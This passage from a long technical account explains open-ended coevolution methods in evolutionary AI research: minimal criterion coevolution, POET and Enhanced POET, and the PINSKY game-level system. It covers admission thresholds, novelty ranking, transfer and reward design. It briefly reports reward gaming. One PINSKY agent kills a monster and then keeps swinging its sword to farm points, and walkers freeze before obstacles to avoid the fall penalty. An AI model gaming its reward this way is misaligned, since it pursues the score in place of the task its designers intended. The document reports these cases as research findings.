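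The size of the solver population affects how often this happens. Suppose that 2 per cent of the mutant solvers that pass the test could solve C′. If each solver were an independent draw, a population of three would have about a 6 per cent chance of containing at least one that could, and a population of 100 about an 87 per cent chance. Real solvers are related and share many failings, so a larger population helps less than this. Still, a maze that no current solver in a small population can solve may be admissible in a large one under the same written rule.

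### Results in mazes

In a single run, Brant and Stanley's 2017 experiment produced a broad range of maze layouts and of successful routes through them. The mazes became more complex, and the networks kept evolving to solve them. Wang and colleagues criticise the method but accept this result, which they describe as "hinting at open-endedness".

That verdict is reasonable, since an ordinary search for a maze solver ends with one network for one maze, while this run produced many of both. But variety over a finite run doesn't show that variety would continue, and the first maze domain limited the size of mazes. Such a limit caps complexity even when the number of possible mazes is enormous. A square grid of 10 by 10 cells has 180 possible internal walls, and so 2¹⁸⁰, or about 10⁵⁴, arrangements, but no route through it can visit more than 100 cells without revisiting one. A run could keep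 producing new layouts for longer than anyone could wait, even after the longest routes had stopped growing.

Brant later let the mazes expand without bound, and the populations continued to make discoveries in the enlarged space. This change removed the most obvious reason for a run to level off. But larger mazes are not necessarily harder in any interesting sense, because a robot that can follow one corridor for 10 metres can probably follow it for 1,000. Evidence of increasing skill has to include whether later mazes require different behaviour from the solvers, as well as their size.

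### Limiting how many solvers a maze can qualify

Under the original rule, one easy maze that every solver can get through is enough to qualify the whole solver population. The solvers' other abilities are then subject to drift, and lines that reproduce reliably may crowd out rarer ones. Researchers in evolutionary computation often address this by measuring how far apart genotypes are and protecting the unusual ones, but this brings back a comparison that someone has to design, and networks with very different weights may behave alike.

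*Diversity preservation in minimal criterion coevolution through resource limitation* (Brant and Stanley, 2020) instead treats each maze as a limited resource. Once a maze has qualified a set number of solvers, a newcomer has to solve a different one to qualify. The populations stayed diverse under this rule without any comparison of genetic distance. With a cap of one in the example above, solver 1 and solver 2 could not both qualify on maze A. Solver 1 could use maze B, but if it had already taken A, solver 2 could not qualify.

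With the cap, a solver's success depends partly on which solvers came before it, much as organisms under soft selection compete for a limited number of places. Solvers are still not ranked by performance, so one that got through a maze early and clumsily keeps its place against a later one that does it well. How strict the test is also depends on the number of mazes and the size of the queue. With 20 mazes and a cap of 5, at most 100 solvers can qualify at once, so a queue with room for 100 can fill only if every maze reaches its cap. With a cap of 50, two easy mazes would be enough to fill that queue, and the cap would hardly matter.

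The cap on solvers per maze also favours diversity among solvers, which the original test does not. When the easy mazes are full, a mutant can join the population only if it can solve a maze that still has room. If those mazes tend to be the hard ones, the cap indirectly favours harder skills, even though nobody scores difficulty. But a maze can also have room because it is new or because it suits solvers that turn in an unusual way.

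### Robot bodies and brains

The same scheme works for other pairs that have to fit together. By 2020 Brant had applied it to simulated robots, with bodies evolving in one population and the controllers that move them in another. The bodies grew more complex, and controllers evolved that could make them walk or crawl purposefully.

Bodies and controllers are difficult to evolve together because a change to the body often ruins a controller that suited the old one. A search that immediately ranks the altered robot against well-adjusted rivals will tend to discard it. In MCC, a new body needs only one controller in the population that can move it well enough to pass, and its descendants then have time to improve or to find better partners. The robot experiments show that the method doesn't depend on mazes, though they tested it only in simulation and on a task, locomotion, that the designers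 chose.

Later researchers have mostly taken a different approach. *Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents* (2025), a survey of work on designing robot bodies and controllers together, treats POET as the foundation for evolving bodies, brains and environments at once. It mentions a version in which a language model proposes increasingly difficult environments for soft robots, and concludes that such open-ended work is still a collection of emerging ideas and not yet a unified method.

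### Does anything reward mastery?

Wang and colleagues make two criticisms of MCC, and both follow from its rules. The first is that once a solver gets through a maze, there is no selection pressure to solve it better. A robot that scrapes along the walls and reaches the exit in 290 of its 300 permitted steps passes just as one that takes 90 steps does. The solution may become a stepping stone to another maze, but the run never shows how well any maze could be solved.

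A solver that gets out of a maze with time and space to spare should have fewer failing offspring than one that barely gets out. This creates some indirect pressure, of the kind that probably raised planting success in Chromaria. But the pressure favours robustness on mazes the solver's line already passes, and robustness on the easiest of them is enough, so it doesn't reward learning a difficult maze thoroughly.

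The same effect probably works against difficult mazes. Suppose some agent can solve nine in ten mutants of an easy maze, but only three in ten mutants of a hard one. If both mazes reproduce equally often, the easy one adds three times as many offspring to its queue. Complexity still rose in the experiments, so something must have outweighed this effect, or it was weaker than in this invented example.

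A designer who wants mastery can add a score, but then the test is no longer purely pass-or-fail. POET does this by training each agent on its own challenge. A score can also distract agents from the goal. PINSKY, a system modelled on POET, evolves video-game levels along with agents to play them. *Transfer Dynamics in Emergent Evolutionary Curricula* (2022) reports that in preliminary runs PINSKY's agents were better at killing monsters than at winning the game. MCC avoids this problem because its solvers are judged only on whether they reach the exit.

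Coevolution can also improve solutions without aiming for the best score on one challenge. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* cites an experiment with environments produced by neural cellular automata, which are grids whose cells repeatedly update their states based on their neighbours' states. In difficult environments, agents that had coevolved with the environments were more robust and more general than agents evolved on them directly. Moving between challenges therefore doesn't have to leave agents mediocre at all of them. The experiment concerns coevolution more broadly, so it doesn't show that MCC's particular tests are enough.

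### Must a new maze be solvable at once?

Wang and colleagues' other criticism is that MCC deletes mazes like C′, which are slightly harder than one already solved. No current agent can solve such a maze, but at least one could learn to in a reasonable time. Because every new maze has to be solvable by the current population, they conclude that complexity can rise only through drift. Solvers have to acquire extra ability by accident, and the mazes that need it have to appear by accident too. POET keeps a challenge that no agent can yet solve if training seems likely to bring progress on it.

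The original two tests reject C′ by design. A larger population of solvers makes such rejections rarer, and the cap gives solvers of neglected mazes an advantage, but neither makes the program keep a promising maze until a solver has learned to solve it.

Another option is to test whether levels are solvable with something other than the current population. In *Co-generation of game levels and game-playing agents* (2020), PINSKY admits a level only if a planning program can complete it. The planner uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible sequences of moves and concentrates on the promising ones. The later PINSKY paper also rejects a level as too easy if an agent moving at random can finish it. The table shows the 2020 results for two versions of a dungeon game, dZelda, and for a space game, Solarfox.

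| Game | Levels in total | Levels admitted | Levels the agents solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| dZelda, one door | 768 | 684 | 443 |
| dZelda, several doors | 1,600 | 1,353 | 173 |
| Solarfox | 1,056 | 448 | 380 |

In the version with several doors, the agents solved only 173 of the admitted levels, about one in eight. The planner had completed the other 1,180, so they were solvable in principle, but no evolving agent completed them during the run. MCC's rule would have kept all of those out. It would also have kept out any of the 173 that no agent could complete when they first appeared, and those are the levels Wang and colleagues worry about losing. Admitting levels before any agent can solve them therefore risks letting in levels that stay unsolved. This was a small problem in Solarfox, where agents solved 85 per cent of the admitted levels, and a large one in the harder version of dZelda.

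The system of Dai and colleagues keeps MCC's stricter rule and discards tasks that none of its current models can solve. Some of these tasks may only have been premature, as C′ was. But the system relies much less on luck to find harder tasks, because it can instruct the language model that writes them to raise the difficulty. Complexity can then rise through the way tasks are proposed, even though the test doesn't favour it.

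The resulting groups of models did well on a measure that resembles the maze test. Dai and colleagues count a benchmark question as covered if at least one model in a group answers it correctly. Groups of three evolved models beat the coverage of three hand-picked expert models by 3.99 per cent on average, ranging from a loss of 0.21 per cent to a gain of 9.69 per cent across four families of base models. The system also ranks the models that pass, so this result can't be credited to the pass-or-fail tests alone. If anything, it suggests that those tests work well as a filter when the pressure for skill comes from another part of the system.

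### What the designers still decide

The designers of an MCC run choose how mazes are encoded, but not the mazes themselves. A change to the encoding let mazes grow without bound, which opened up outcomes that the two tests had always allowed but the old format had excluded. *Minimal criterion artist collective* (2022), which used MCC to generate images and music, says that the method puts the emphasis on designing the creative medium.

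Mutation rates matter for a similar reason. Suppose mutation adds a wall three times as often as it removes one. Each mutation then adds half a wall on average, so if the test rejected none of the mazes, a lineage would gain about 50 walls over 100 mutations, even though the test never favoured complexity. A designer could remove this upward push by setting the two rates equal, without changing either test.

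The sizes of the queues determine how much variation the populations can hold and how long a maze or solver has to leave descendants. The cap determines how many solvers can qualify to reproduce by solving the same maze. These settings are not specific to any maze, but in a run with 20 mazes, a cap of 5, unlike a cap of 50, pushes solvers to spread out across the mazes.

Finally, the designers have to define "solved". They must decide whether the exit is a point or a region, and whether the robot has 300 steps or 3,000. If its sensors are noisy, they must also decide how often it has to succeed. A robot that gets out half the time has only about a 1 per cent chance of succeeding in at least nine trials out of ten, while one that gets out 95 per cent of the time has a 91 per cent chance. By requiring at least nine successes in ten, a designer could demand a good deal of the mastery that Wang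 and colleagues find missing, and still give no solver credit for exceeding the standard.

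## How does POET decide which challenges survive?

POET, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, can keep a challenge that no current agent can solve and train an agent on it. Minimal criterion coevolution deletes a maze that no current solver can get through, even if a little practice would be enough. POET's challenges are two-dimensional obstacle courses, and its agents are neural networks that control a simulated two-legged walker. POET still uses a pass-or-fail test for admission, and a new course passes if a walker's score on it falls within a fixed band. But it also ranks courses by novelty and trains walkers to score as highly as they can.

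### Courses, walkers and the main loop

POET keeps a list of pairs, each made up of a course and the network learning to cross it. The network controls a walker that has a hull and two legs, with motors at the hips and knees. The network receives 24 numbers. Ten are distances to the terrain in different directions, and the rest describe the body's position and movement. Two hidden layers of 40 units turn these into four motor commands, so training adjusts about 2,800 weights.

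POET encodes each course as a short list of numbers that give a range of heights for stumps, a range of widths for gaps, the height and number of steps in staircases, and the roughness of the ground. A stored random seed fixes the exact layout. Mutation raises or lowers some or all of the numbers in the list by fixed amounts, such as 0.2 for stump height and 0.4 for gap width, so very difficult courses take many generations to appear. The first mutation to add gaps allows widths of up to 0.8, and reaching 6.0, which Wang and colleagues count as difficult, takes at least 13 more mutations.

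The run begins with one flat course and a network with random weights. The program then repeats the following steps.

1. At set intervals, it mutates courses whose walkers are doing well and admits some of the offspring.
2. If this brings the population above its limit, which was 20 courses in the main experiment, it retires the oldest courses along with their walkers.
3. It gives every remaining walker one step of training on its own course.
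4. At set intervals, it tries the walkers on one another's courses. If an outsider does better than a course's own walker, a copy of the outsider takes over.

POET retires courses based only on age. It removes the oldest first, whether a walker excels on it or none can finish it. Once admitted, a course never has to pass the admission test again.

### How a walker earns its score

At each time step, the walker receives a reward according to this rule:

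- if it falls: −100
- otherwise: 130 × Δ*x* − 5 × Δ(hull angle) − 0.00035 × (applied torque)

Δ*x* is the distance it moved forward in that step. The other two terms encourage it to keep its hull straight and use its motors sparingly. An attempt ends when the walker falls, reaches the far end or uses up 2,000 time steps, and its score is the sum of the rewards. A walker that earns 150 and then falls ends with 50, the same score as one that earns 50 and then stands still. Because a fall loses 100 points, a walker can score higher by stopping in front of a dangerous obstacle than by trying to cross it.

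Training uses an evolution strategy. In each step, the program makes 512 randomly altered copies of the network, runs them on the course and moves the original weights towards the alterations that scored well:

θ(new) = θ + α × [*E*₁ε₁ + *E*₂ε₂ + … + *E*ₙεₙ] / (*n*σ)

Here θ is the list of weights, εᵢ is the random change in copy *i*, *E*ᵢ is that copy's score, and *n* is the number of copies. σ sets the size of the changes, and α sets the length of the step. Implementations usually convert the scores to ranks first, so that one extreme result doesn't dominate. For example, suppose a single weight starts at 0.50 and has two copies, with ε at +1 and −1, σ at 0.1 and α at 0.01. If the first copy does better and the ranks become +0.5 and −0.5, the weight moves to 0.55.

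This criterion is scored and demanding. A walker that already scores 280 keeps training towards 290, although no threshold requires it to.

### The thresholds

The algorithm and its evaluation use three standards, all in units of the same reward.

| Score | Which walker earns it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| At least 200 | The course's own walker | The course may have offspring |
| 50 to 300 | A copy of the parent's walker, then the best walker available | The new course may enter the population |
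| At least 230, and the walker reaches the far end | The course's own walker | The course counts as solved |

The lower limit of 50 keeps out courses on which the walker makes little progress, and the upper limit of 300 keeps out those it can already cross easily. Wang and colleagues use the 230 mark only to report results. They chose it after watching the walkers, as a sign of reasonable efficiency. It doesn't affect which courses survive, so a course can have offspring when its walker scores 200, before the course counts as solved.

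### Which of the passing courses enter

When new courses are due, the program draws parents at random from the eligible courses and makes 512 offspring. Each inherits a copy of its parent's walker. According to the supplement to the 2019 paper, the program first deletes every offspring on which the inherited walker scores below 50 or above 300, and ranks the rest by novelty. It then goes down the ranking and tries every active walker on each candidate, both as it is and after one step of training on that course. The best becomes the candidate's walker, and the program applies the 50-to-300 test again. It admits each candidate that passes, and stops when it reaches a cap.

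The main text of the paper gives a different order, in which the courses with the lowest scores enter first when more pass than the cap allows, but the evidence strongly favours ranking by novelty. Novelty determines the order in the supplement's prose and pseudocode, and in *POET* (2019), a plain-language account that Wang and colleagues published with the paper. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) describes a later version of the system that also admits only the most novel of the courses that pass.

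POET ranks the courses that fall between its two score limits by novelty, so difficulty matters only at those limits. A course on which the walker scores 60 has no advantage over one on which it scores 290. If low scores had priority instead, POET would favour the hardest courses in the band, and its admission rule would be a scored criterion for difficulty.

Like novelty search, POET measures novelty as the average distance to the nearest neighbours, in this case five, but it compares the encodings of courses rather than the behaviour of walkers. The neighbours come from the active courses and an archive of retired ones. A course with an unusual combination of gap widths and stump heights ranks highly, even if a walker crosses it with an ordinary gait.

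The novelty ranking may narrow the candidates more than the test does. Suppose, with invented figures, that 256 of the 512 offspring pass the test both times and the cap is 8. The test then removes half the candidates, a reduction of 1 bit. The ranking cuts the remaining 256 to 8, a further 5 bits.

### One course at three moments

Imagine a course with moderately wide gaps that mutation might produce at any of three points in a run. The scores are again invented.

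| When the course appears | Copy of the parent's walker | Best walker available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iteration 3,000 | 45 | not tried | too hard |
| Iteration 4,500 | 120 | 170 | may enter |
| Iteration 9,000 | 120 | 310 | too easy |

At iteration 3,000, the inherited walker crosses a few gaps, falls and scores 45. The program deletes the course without testing any other walker on it, even if one from another course could have scored 120. At this stage the criterion depends on a single walker, although Wang and colleagues describe it as matching courses to the current population.

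At iteration 4,500, the course has a different parent, whose walker scores 120. If the course is novel enough to be considered, the program tries the other walkers and finds one that scores 170. The course enters with a copy of that walker, and training begins. When the score reaches 200, the course can have offspring. The course counts as solved when the walker scores 230 and reaches the far end. After the course retires, its encoding stays in the archive, where it makes near-copies less novel.

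If the course first appears at iteration 9,000, it passes the first test with the same score of 120. But by then a walker trained on another course can score 310 on it, so the second test rejects it as too easy.

The thresholds and terrain are the same in all three cases, but the walkers have improved. A fixed range of scores therefore lets in harder courses as a run goes on, much as a fixed colour rule let Chromaria's creatures match new colours as bodies accumulated. In POET, most of the improvement comes from deliberate training.

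### Training on the hard courses directly

Wang and colleagues tested whether walkers needed this history by training new ones from scratch on courses that POET had created and solved. They used the same evolution strategy, with five runs per course and up to 16,000 training steps per run. POET's own walkers had scored above 230 on all of these courses.

| Course | Best score from direct training |
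|---|---|
| Wide gaps | 17.9 |
| Rough hills | 39.6 |
| High stumps | 13.6 |
| Very large downward steps | 24.0 |
| Mixed gaps and stumps on rough ground | 19.2 |

The directly trained walkers had learned to move forward a little and then freeze. One slowly lowered a foot to the bottom of the first wide gap and balanced there until time ran out. It avoided the penalty for falling, but no small change in its behavior would have carried it across.

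All five scores are below 50. If these walkers had been the best in a POET run, the admission test would have rejected every course. POET could admit the courses only because it already had walkers that had learned most of the necessary skill on easier terrain.

The comparison favours POET, since Wang and colleagues chose the courses from among those it had solved. It shows that POET solved courses that direct training could not, but not that POET would solve a difficult course someone else had picked. Wang and colleagues say that POET can't guarantee reaching a particular target. They report a statistical test for each course (*p* < 0.01), but POET contributes only one score per course, so the test treats that score as if it were the average of many runs. The conclusion hardly depends on the test, because the gaps in score are nearly 200 points.

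### A gradual curriculum

A fairer baseline would, like POET, start with easy courses. Wang and colleagues built one by training a new walker on a series of courses that began with flat ground and progressed towards a target course POET had solved. At each stage, every number in the course's encoding either stayed the same or rose by one mutation step, with equal probability, until it reached the target value. The walker moved to the next course when it scored 200, the same score a walker must reach in POET before its course can have offspring.

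A target course is "challenging" if it meets one of three conditions, "very challenging" if it meets two and "extremely challenging" if it meets all three. The conditions are stumps of at least 2.4, gaps of at least 6.0 and roughness of at least 4.5, which are 1.2, 2 and 4.5 times the corresponding values in the standard "hardcore" version of the walking task. Counting from when each course appeared, POET took an average of 638 iterations to solve challenging courses, 1,180 to solve very challenging ones and 2,178 to solve extremely challenging ones.

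The gradual curriculum often solved targets at the lowest difficulty level but failed at the two higher levels, and it stopped further from the harder targets. These failures suggest that raising difficulty along a direct path to the target can leave out skills the target requires. A badly built curriculum doesn't fully explain them, since it often solved the easiest targets.

Each curriculum attempt had the same number of training steps that POET had used on the line of courses and transfers leading to the target. This is a fair comparison for one path, but it leaves out the computation needed to find that path. POET was training walkers on up to 19 other courses at the same time, and nobody knew in advance which would be useful. The experiment therefore can't show whether the curriculum would have caught up given the whole population's computing time.

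Later experiments broadly support the result, though not for every kind of challenge. The 2020 version of POET again solved late courses that direct training and a smooth curriculum could not, including when Wang and colleagues replaced the evolution strategy with a standard reinforcement learning method. *Co-generation of game levels and game-playing agents* reports that direct training failed on late dungeon levels from PINSKY but solved a late level of the game Solarfox from scratch, so some challenges that appear late in a run can be solved without it.

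### What transfer adds

A walker training on its own course improves only through small changes, so it may reach a gait that no small change makes better. Transfer can replace it with a walker from another course, which may have learned a better gait while solving a different problem.

In three runs of 25,200 iterations, Wang and colleagues counted how often POET tested a group of agents from other courses as possible replacements for a course's current agent, and how often one of them replaced it.

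| Run | Replacement attempts | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18,894 | 53.62% |
| 2 | 19,014 | 49.26% |
| 3 | 18,798 | 48.89% |

These percentages probably overstate how often transfer helped. Training and scores are partly random, and the program picks the best of up to 38 candidates (19 outsiders and a slightly trained version of each), so some will win by luck. In 2020, Wang and colleagues said the high figure suggested many false positives. When they required an outsider to beat the best of the incumbent's last five scores, the success rate fell to 22.31 per cent. The system still reached the same levels of difficulty, with about a fifth less computation.

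Better evidence for transfer comes from three more runs of POET that Wang and colleagues did without it. These runs solved no extremely challenging courses and covered less of the space of possible courses. To measure coverage, the team sampled 1,000 courses at each level of difficulty and calculated how far each one was from the nearest course that a run had created and solved. The difference was highly significant (*p* < 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶), but the test counted 3,000 sampled courses as its data points. Because there were only three runs with transfer and three without, the failure to solve any extremely challenging courses without transfer is more persuasive than the *p*-value.

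There were few runs because each took about ten days on 256 processor cores. Transfers account for a good part of that computation. The 2020 version attempted them every 25 iterations, and the 2019 totals are consistent with the same interval. With 20 courses, 25 iterations include 500 ordinary training steps, and a full round of transfers adds another 380, because each course trains the agents from the other 19 for one step.

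*Transfer Dynamics in Emergent Evolutionary Curricula* examined which kinds of transfer occur in PINSKY, grouping dungeon levels by features such as the number of monsters and the length of the route to the key. Most transfers took place between similar levels. Yet in the runs that kept the admission test, between 39 and 75 per cent of the solved levels had involved a transfer from a different group. The paper concludes that such transfers are rare but crucial. The figures alone don't prove that they are crucial, because a level that had such a transfer might have been solvable without it. But together with the results of the POET runs that had no transfer, they make it likely that agents acquire some of the skills they lack from dissimilar challenges.

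### The kneeling walker

In one case, a transfer made a difference. On the original flat course, a walker learned to move forward on bent knees. At iteration 400, the course produced an offspring with small stumps, which received a copy of the kneeling walker. The copy kept stumbling, but over several hundred iterations of training it learned to stand up and jump over the stumps.

At iteration 1,175, POET copied this walker back to the flat course, where it replaced the kneeling one. The new walker then developed a faster upright gait that used less energy. Given 3,000 iterations, the kneeling walker reached a score of 309 and the upright one 349. Wang and colleagues also trained the kneeling walker for 3,000 iterations on flat ground with transfer turned off, and its gait did not change in any important way.

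With a score of 309, the kneeling walker had already passed every standard in the algorithm, so its course could have offspring and counted as solved. A system that used only those standards would have had no basis for replacing it. The upright walker took over because transfer compares scores, and it kept improving because training rewards every extra point. Assuming both walkers finished the course, they earned the same total from the distance term, so the upright walker's 40 extra points came from lower penalties, mainly for effort.

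The agent also developed the better gait by training on a harder course and then returning to an easier one. A curriculum that only raised the difficulty would never have returned it to flat ground. In their plain-language account, Wang and colleagues conclude more generally that learning a harder task can lead to a better solution to a simpler one.

### What the test does

POET uses a minimal criterion only to decide which new courses to admit. It then trains walkers to score well on those courses. Wang and colleagues complained that nothing in minimal criterion coevolution rewards mastery, and POET addresses this by adding scores rather than by improving the criterion.

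| Step | Basis of the decision | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Having offspring | Walker's score against 200 | pass-or-fail |
| Admission | Walker's score against 50 and 300 | pass-or-fail |
| Order of admission | Distance from other courses | ranking |
| Training | Scores of 512 altered networks | ranking |
| Transfer | Scores of competing walkers | ranking |
| Retirement | Age | neither |

The admission test controls only difficulty. It rejects courses that are hopelessly hard or already easy, so that training isn't wasted on them. Training improves the walkers, and the novelty ranking favours unusual courses over familiar ones. Transfer carries skills to courses whose own walkers have stopped improving.

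The 2019 experiments measured only some of these contributions. Wang and colleagues tested POET without transfer and compared the full system with direct training and with a curriculum. They didn't test versions without the admission test or without the novelty ranking, so their results don't show how much of POET's success is due to having a weak test.

PINSKY provides some evidence, because its designers removed the test, in which a planning program and a random player try each level. Without it, most of the levels in a run came to resemble one another, the agents solved a smaller share of them, and transfers between different kinds of level became less common. In that system, the test saved computing time and also helped maintain the variety that transfer depended on.

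This evidence comes from only two runs without the test, one for each version of the dungeon game. PINSKY also uses a different check from POET's band of scores, and its main loop doesn't rank by novelty. POET's novelty ranking might have preserved variety even without the test. But a course with impossible gaps can be very novel, so ranking by novelty alone could easily fill the population with courses that no walker would ever cross.

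### New terrain and an old goal

Over a run, POET produces terrain that nobody designed, and walkers that jump, balance and climb down in ways nobody specified. The reward formula stays the same. On both the flat course at the beginning and the roughest course at the end, a walker gains 130 points for each unit of distance, loses points at the same rates for tilt and torque, and loses 100 for a fall. In the terms of Colas and colleagues, the run creates new tasks but no new goals, because the designers set both the description of what to achieve and the function that measures progress.

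A jump over a stump doesn't change this. It is a new way to move forward, and training keeps it because it raises the score. If a walker found a graceful jump that didn't move it forward, the formula would lower its score for the effort, and training would tend to remove the jump.

The reward formula also influences which terrain survives, because every threshold is set in reward points. Suppose a walker earns 330 points for distance on a new course and loses 20 for torque. It scores 310, so the course is rejected as too easy. If the designers had made the torque penalty five times as large, the same walk would score 230 and the course would be admitted. The admission test therefore depends on the designers' choice of goal, although it doesn't refer to any particular course.

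PINSKY shows what can happen when such a formula is badly chosen. Its dungeon game gave points for killing monsters as well as for collecting the key and opening the door. One agent took the key, moved a step, killed a monster and then kept swinging its sword indefinitely. New levels could not correct the problem because they all used the same scoring. The designers replaced the reward by hand with one that gave points only for reaching the goal, and more points for reaching it quickly. In the version with one door, the share of admitted levels that agents solved rose from about 64 per cent to 90 and 83 per cent in two new runs. With several doors, it rose from 12.7 to 29 per cent.

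Wang and colleagues thought that reward functions must ultimately change too, but they left giving each course its own reward to future work. They suggested that a course's encoding could include its reward function, so that both would evolve together. Later systems have taken up parts of this idea. According to *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites*, OMNI-EPIC uses language models to generate both environments and rewards. *Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026) reverses POET's arrangement by keeping the environment fixed and evolving only the reward programs, with an agent trained to maximise each one.

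## How far does the space of possible challenges settle the outcome?

POET builds its courses from a short list of numbers, so a run can raise the stumps, widen the gaps and roughen the ground, but it cannot produce another kind of obstacle. In 2020 Wang and colleagues gave the system a much larger space of courses, and it kept producing useful new ones for about three times as long. Later systems write their challenges as text or program code, which can describe almost anything, including a new reward. As the space grows, the outcome depends less on the space itself and more on what the agents can learn and what the proposal mechanism tends to propose.

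### Terrain drawn by a network

Enhanced POET, the 2020 system, stores each course as a small neural network called a compositional pattern-producing network. The program feeds each horizontal position along the course into the network and reads the output as the height of the ground there. A network that outputs its input unchanged produces a slope, and one that contains a sine function can produce waves.

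NEAT, the method that Lehman and Stanley used for their maze robots, evolves these networks. The first networks have no hidden nodes, so early courses are mostly flat or sloped, and complex terrain appears as the networks grow. The mutation settings slightly favor growth, with a 0.1 probability of adding a node and a 0.075 probability of deleting one.

Wang and colleagues write that the networks can in theory express any landscape at any resolution, but this is true only of landscapes with a single, fixed height at each position. Every challenge in the new space is therefore still ground to walk over. Enhanced POET cannot produce an overhang, a tunnel or a moving platform, because these need more than one height at a position or a height that changes with time.

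### Novelty as a change in ranking

The original system measured a course's novelty by comparing its list of numbers with those of other courses. This doesn't work when networks generate the courses, because two very different networks may produce nearly the same terrain. Wang and colleagues therefore measured novelty by how agents rank on a course, not by its terrain, reasoning that a new kind of challenge should change which agents do best. For example, a walker that keeps one leg raised may come last on flat ground, where this wastes energy, but first among high stumps.

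The program describes each course in three steps.

1. **Evaluate.** It runs every active and archived agent on the course and records their scores.
2. **Clip.** It raises very low scores to a lower bound and reduces very high ones to an upper bound, so that differences between two hopeless walkers, or between two fully competent ones, don't count.
3. **Rank.** It replaces the scores with ranks, spaced evenly from −0.5 for the worst agent to 0.5 for the best.

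Here are five agents on two courses, with invented scores and with bounds of 50 and 300.

| Agent | Flat: score | Clipped | Rank value | Stumps: score | Clipped | Rank value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 320 | 300 | 0.5 | 20 | 50 | −0.5 |
| B | 290 | 290 | 0.25 | 70 | 70 | −0.25 |
| C | 240 | 240 | 0 | 130 | 130 | 0.25 |
| D | 180 | 180 | −0.25 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| E | 110 | 110 | −0.5 | 210 | 210 | 0.5 |

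The distance between the two courses is the square root of the summed squared differences between rank values:

√(1² + 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25² + 1²) = √2.375 ≈ 1.54

A complete reversal of the order would give a distance of √2.5, or about 1.58, so the stumps come close to the greatest possible difference. A third course, a gentle slope, lowers every agent's score by 40 points compared with flat ground. The scores become 280, 250, 200, 140 and 70, but the order stays the same, so the distance from the flat course is zero. Making a course harder adds no novelty unless it affects some agents more than others. As before, a course's novelty is its average distance to its five nearest neighbours.

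The measure can distinguish courses only if agents have different strengths, because every distance would be zero if the agents ranked in the same order on every course. Enhanced POET does produce specialists. When Wang and colleagues tested the agents from a run's first 80 solved courses on all 80, no agent could solve most of them. The measure also depends on the reward formula, because the ranks come from scores. Two courses that require quite different gaits count as identical if the agents rank in the same order on both.

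Wang and colleagues tested the new measure with the old encoding, leaving everything else unchanged. It led to courses as varied and difficult as those from the original, hand-designed measure, but took 82.4 per cent more computation. They considered this promising because the new measure could apply to almost any domain, whereas the original suited only that one.

### The original system levels off

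To compare the two systems, Wang and colleagues counted the novel challenges that each created and solved, a measure they call ANNECS. A course counts if it is neither too hard nor too easy when tested against every agent the run has produced so far, including archived ones, and if some agent eventually solves it. The count does not use the ranking measure. A course is "novel" here if it is not too easy for any existing agent, so two similar courses can both count.

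Over five runs of each system, the counts initially rose at about the same rate. The original system's count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations, while the enhanced system's kept rising until the runs ended at 60,000. The enhanced system's count rose slightly more slowly after 30,000, which Wang and colleagues attribute to harder courses needing more training before they can have offspring.

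They attribute the plateau to the old encoding, which allows only a few types of obstacle. This is plausible, because gaps can widen and stumps can rise only until no walker could get past them. Once the agents have mastered most of the courses below that limit, nearly every new course is either too easy or impossible. But the two systems also differ in how they measure novelty and how they transfer agents, so the comparison can't isolate the encoding's effect.

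In other experiments with the old encoding, the new novelty measure and the new transfer rule each led to the same range of difficulty as the original versions, and changed only the amount of computation needed to reach it. This suggests that neither change kept the enhanced system going. But these experiments tested one change at a time, and they measured how difficult the solved courses were, not how long the count kept rising. The new encoding is probably the main cause. A run of 60,000 iterations with both changes and the old encoding would show whether it is, but Wang and colleagues did not report one.

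The gaps are partly due to how much computation each run takes. A single run of Enhanced POET took about 12 days on 750 processor cores, or some 216,000 core-hours. Wang and colleagues expect the enhanced system's count to flatten eventually, once no new ground is left that their walker could physically cross.

### Fifteen courses as targets

A larger space contains more courses that no agent can solve. Wang and colleagues tested whether agents trained in the ordinary way could solve courses that Enhanced POET had solved. From each of five runs, they took one course from the first tenth of those solved, one from the middle and one from the last tenth. Each time they chose the course with the lowest initial score, which they treated as a sign of difficulty.

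They then tried to solve these 15 targets in two ways. One approach trained a new walker directly on the target. The other used a curriculum that began on flat ground and raised the terrain towards its full height in steps of 2 per cent whenever the walker scored well enough. They tested each approach with two training algorithms, POET's evolution strategy and a standard reinforcement learning method called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). They made five attempts at each combination of target, approach and algorithm, for a total of 300 runs. Each run had as much simulated time as POET had spent on the target, on its ancestors and on transfers to them.

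These controls solved early targets and some middle ones, but no late ones. As in 2019, the choice of targets and the budget both favour POET.

Every late course was in the space from the beginning, since some network could have drawn it at the first iteration. The encoding determined which courses could exist, but when POET could admit them depended on the walkers' history, as in the original system.

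### The agent's own capacity

In Enhanced POET, the networks that generate terrain can grow, but the walkers' networks stay at two layers of 40 units. Nasir, Beukman and colleagues (2022), in *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-ended Learning*, tested whether this fixed size becomes a limit by using NEAT to evolve walkers whose networks can grow too. They tried two rules for transferring walkers between courses. One compared scores, as in Enhanced POET. The other moved a group of networks to another course if their structure was similar to that of the networks already there.

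| Walker's network | Training method | Count of novel courses solved |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, two layers of 20 | Evolution strategy | Much lower, under 80 in the whole run |
| Fixed, two layers of 40 | Evolution strategy | Slows after about 13,000 iterations |
| Growing, transfer by score | NEAT | Higher, with a slight slowdown |
| Growing, transfer by similarity | NEAT | Highest, with a steady rise |

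The comparison between the two fixed networks is cleaner because they differ only in size. With the same sensors and motors, the network with two layers of 20 units has about 1,000 adjustable weights, and the one with two layers of 40 has about 2,800. The smaller network solved far fewer courses, so an agent's capacity can limit a run even when the space of courses is the same.

The benefit of growth is less certain. Nasir and colleagues conclude that fixed networks stagnate because they run out of capacity, but their most successful walkers had the fewest nodes for most of the run. If a smaller network can solve more courses, 80 hidden units were probably enough. The growing networks may have done better because of how their connections were arranged, or because NEAT explored more widely than the evolution strategy. The most successful version also used the most simulations.

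Nasir and colleagues ran each system only twice, and each run took 50,000 to 200,000 processor-hours. To save computation, they also halved the number of active courses to 20. That may be why their fixed network slowed at about 13,000 iterations, while Wang and colleagues' network of the same size kept up an almost steady pace to 60,000.

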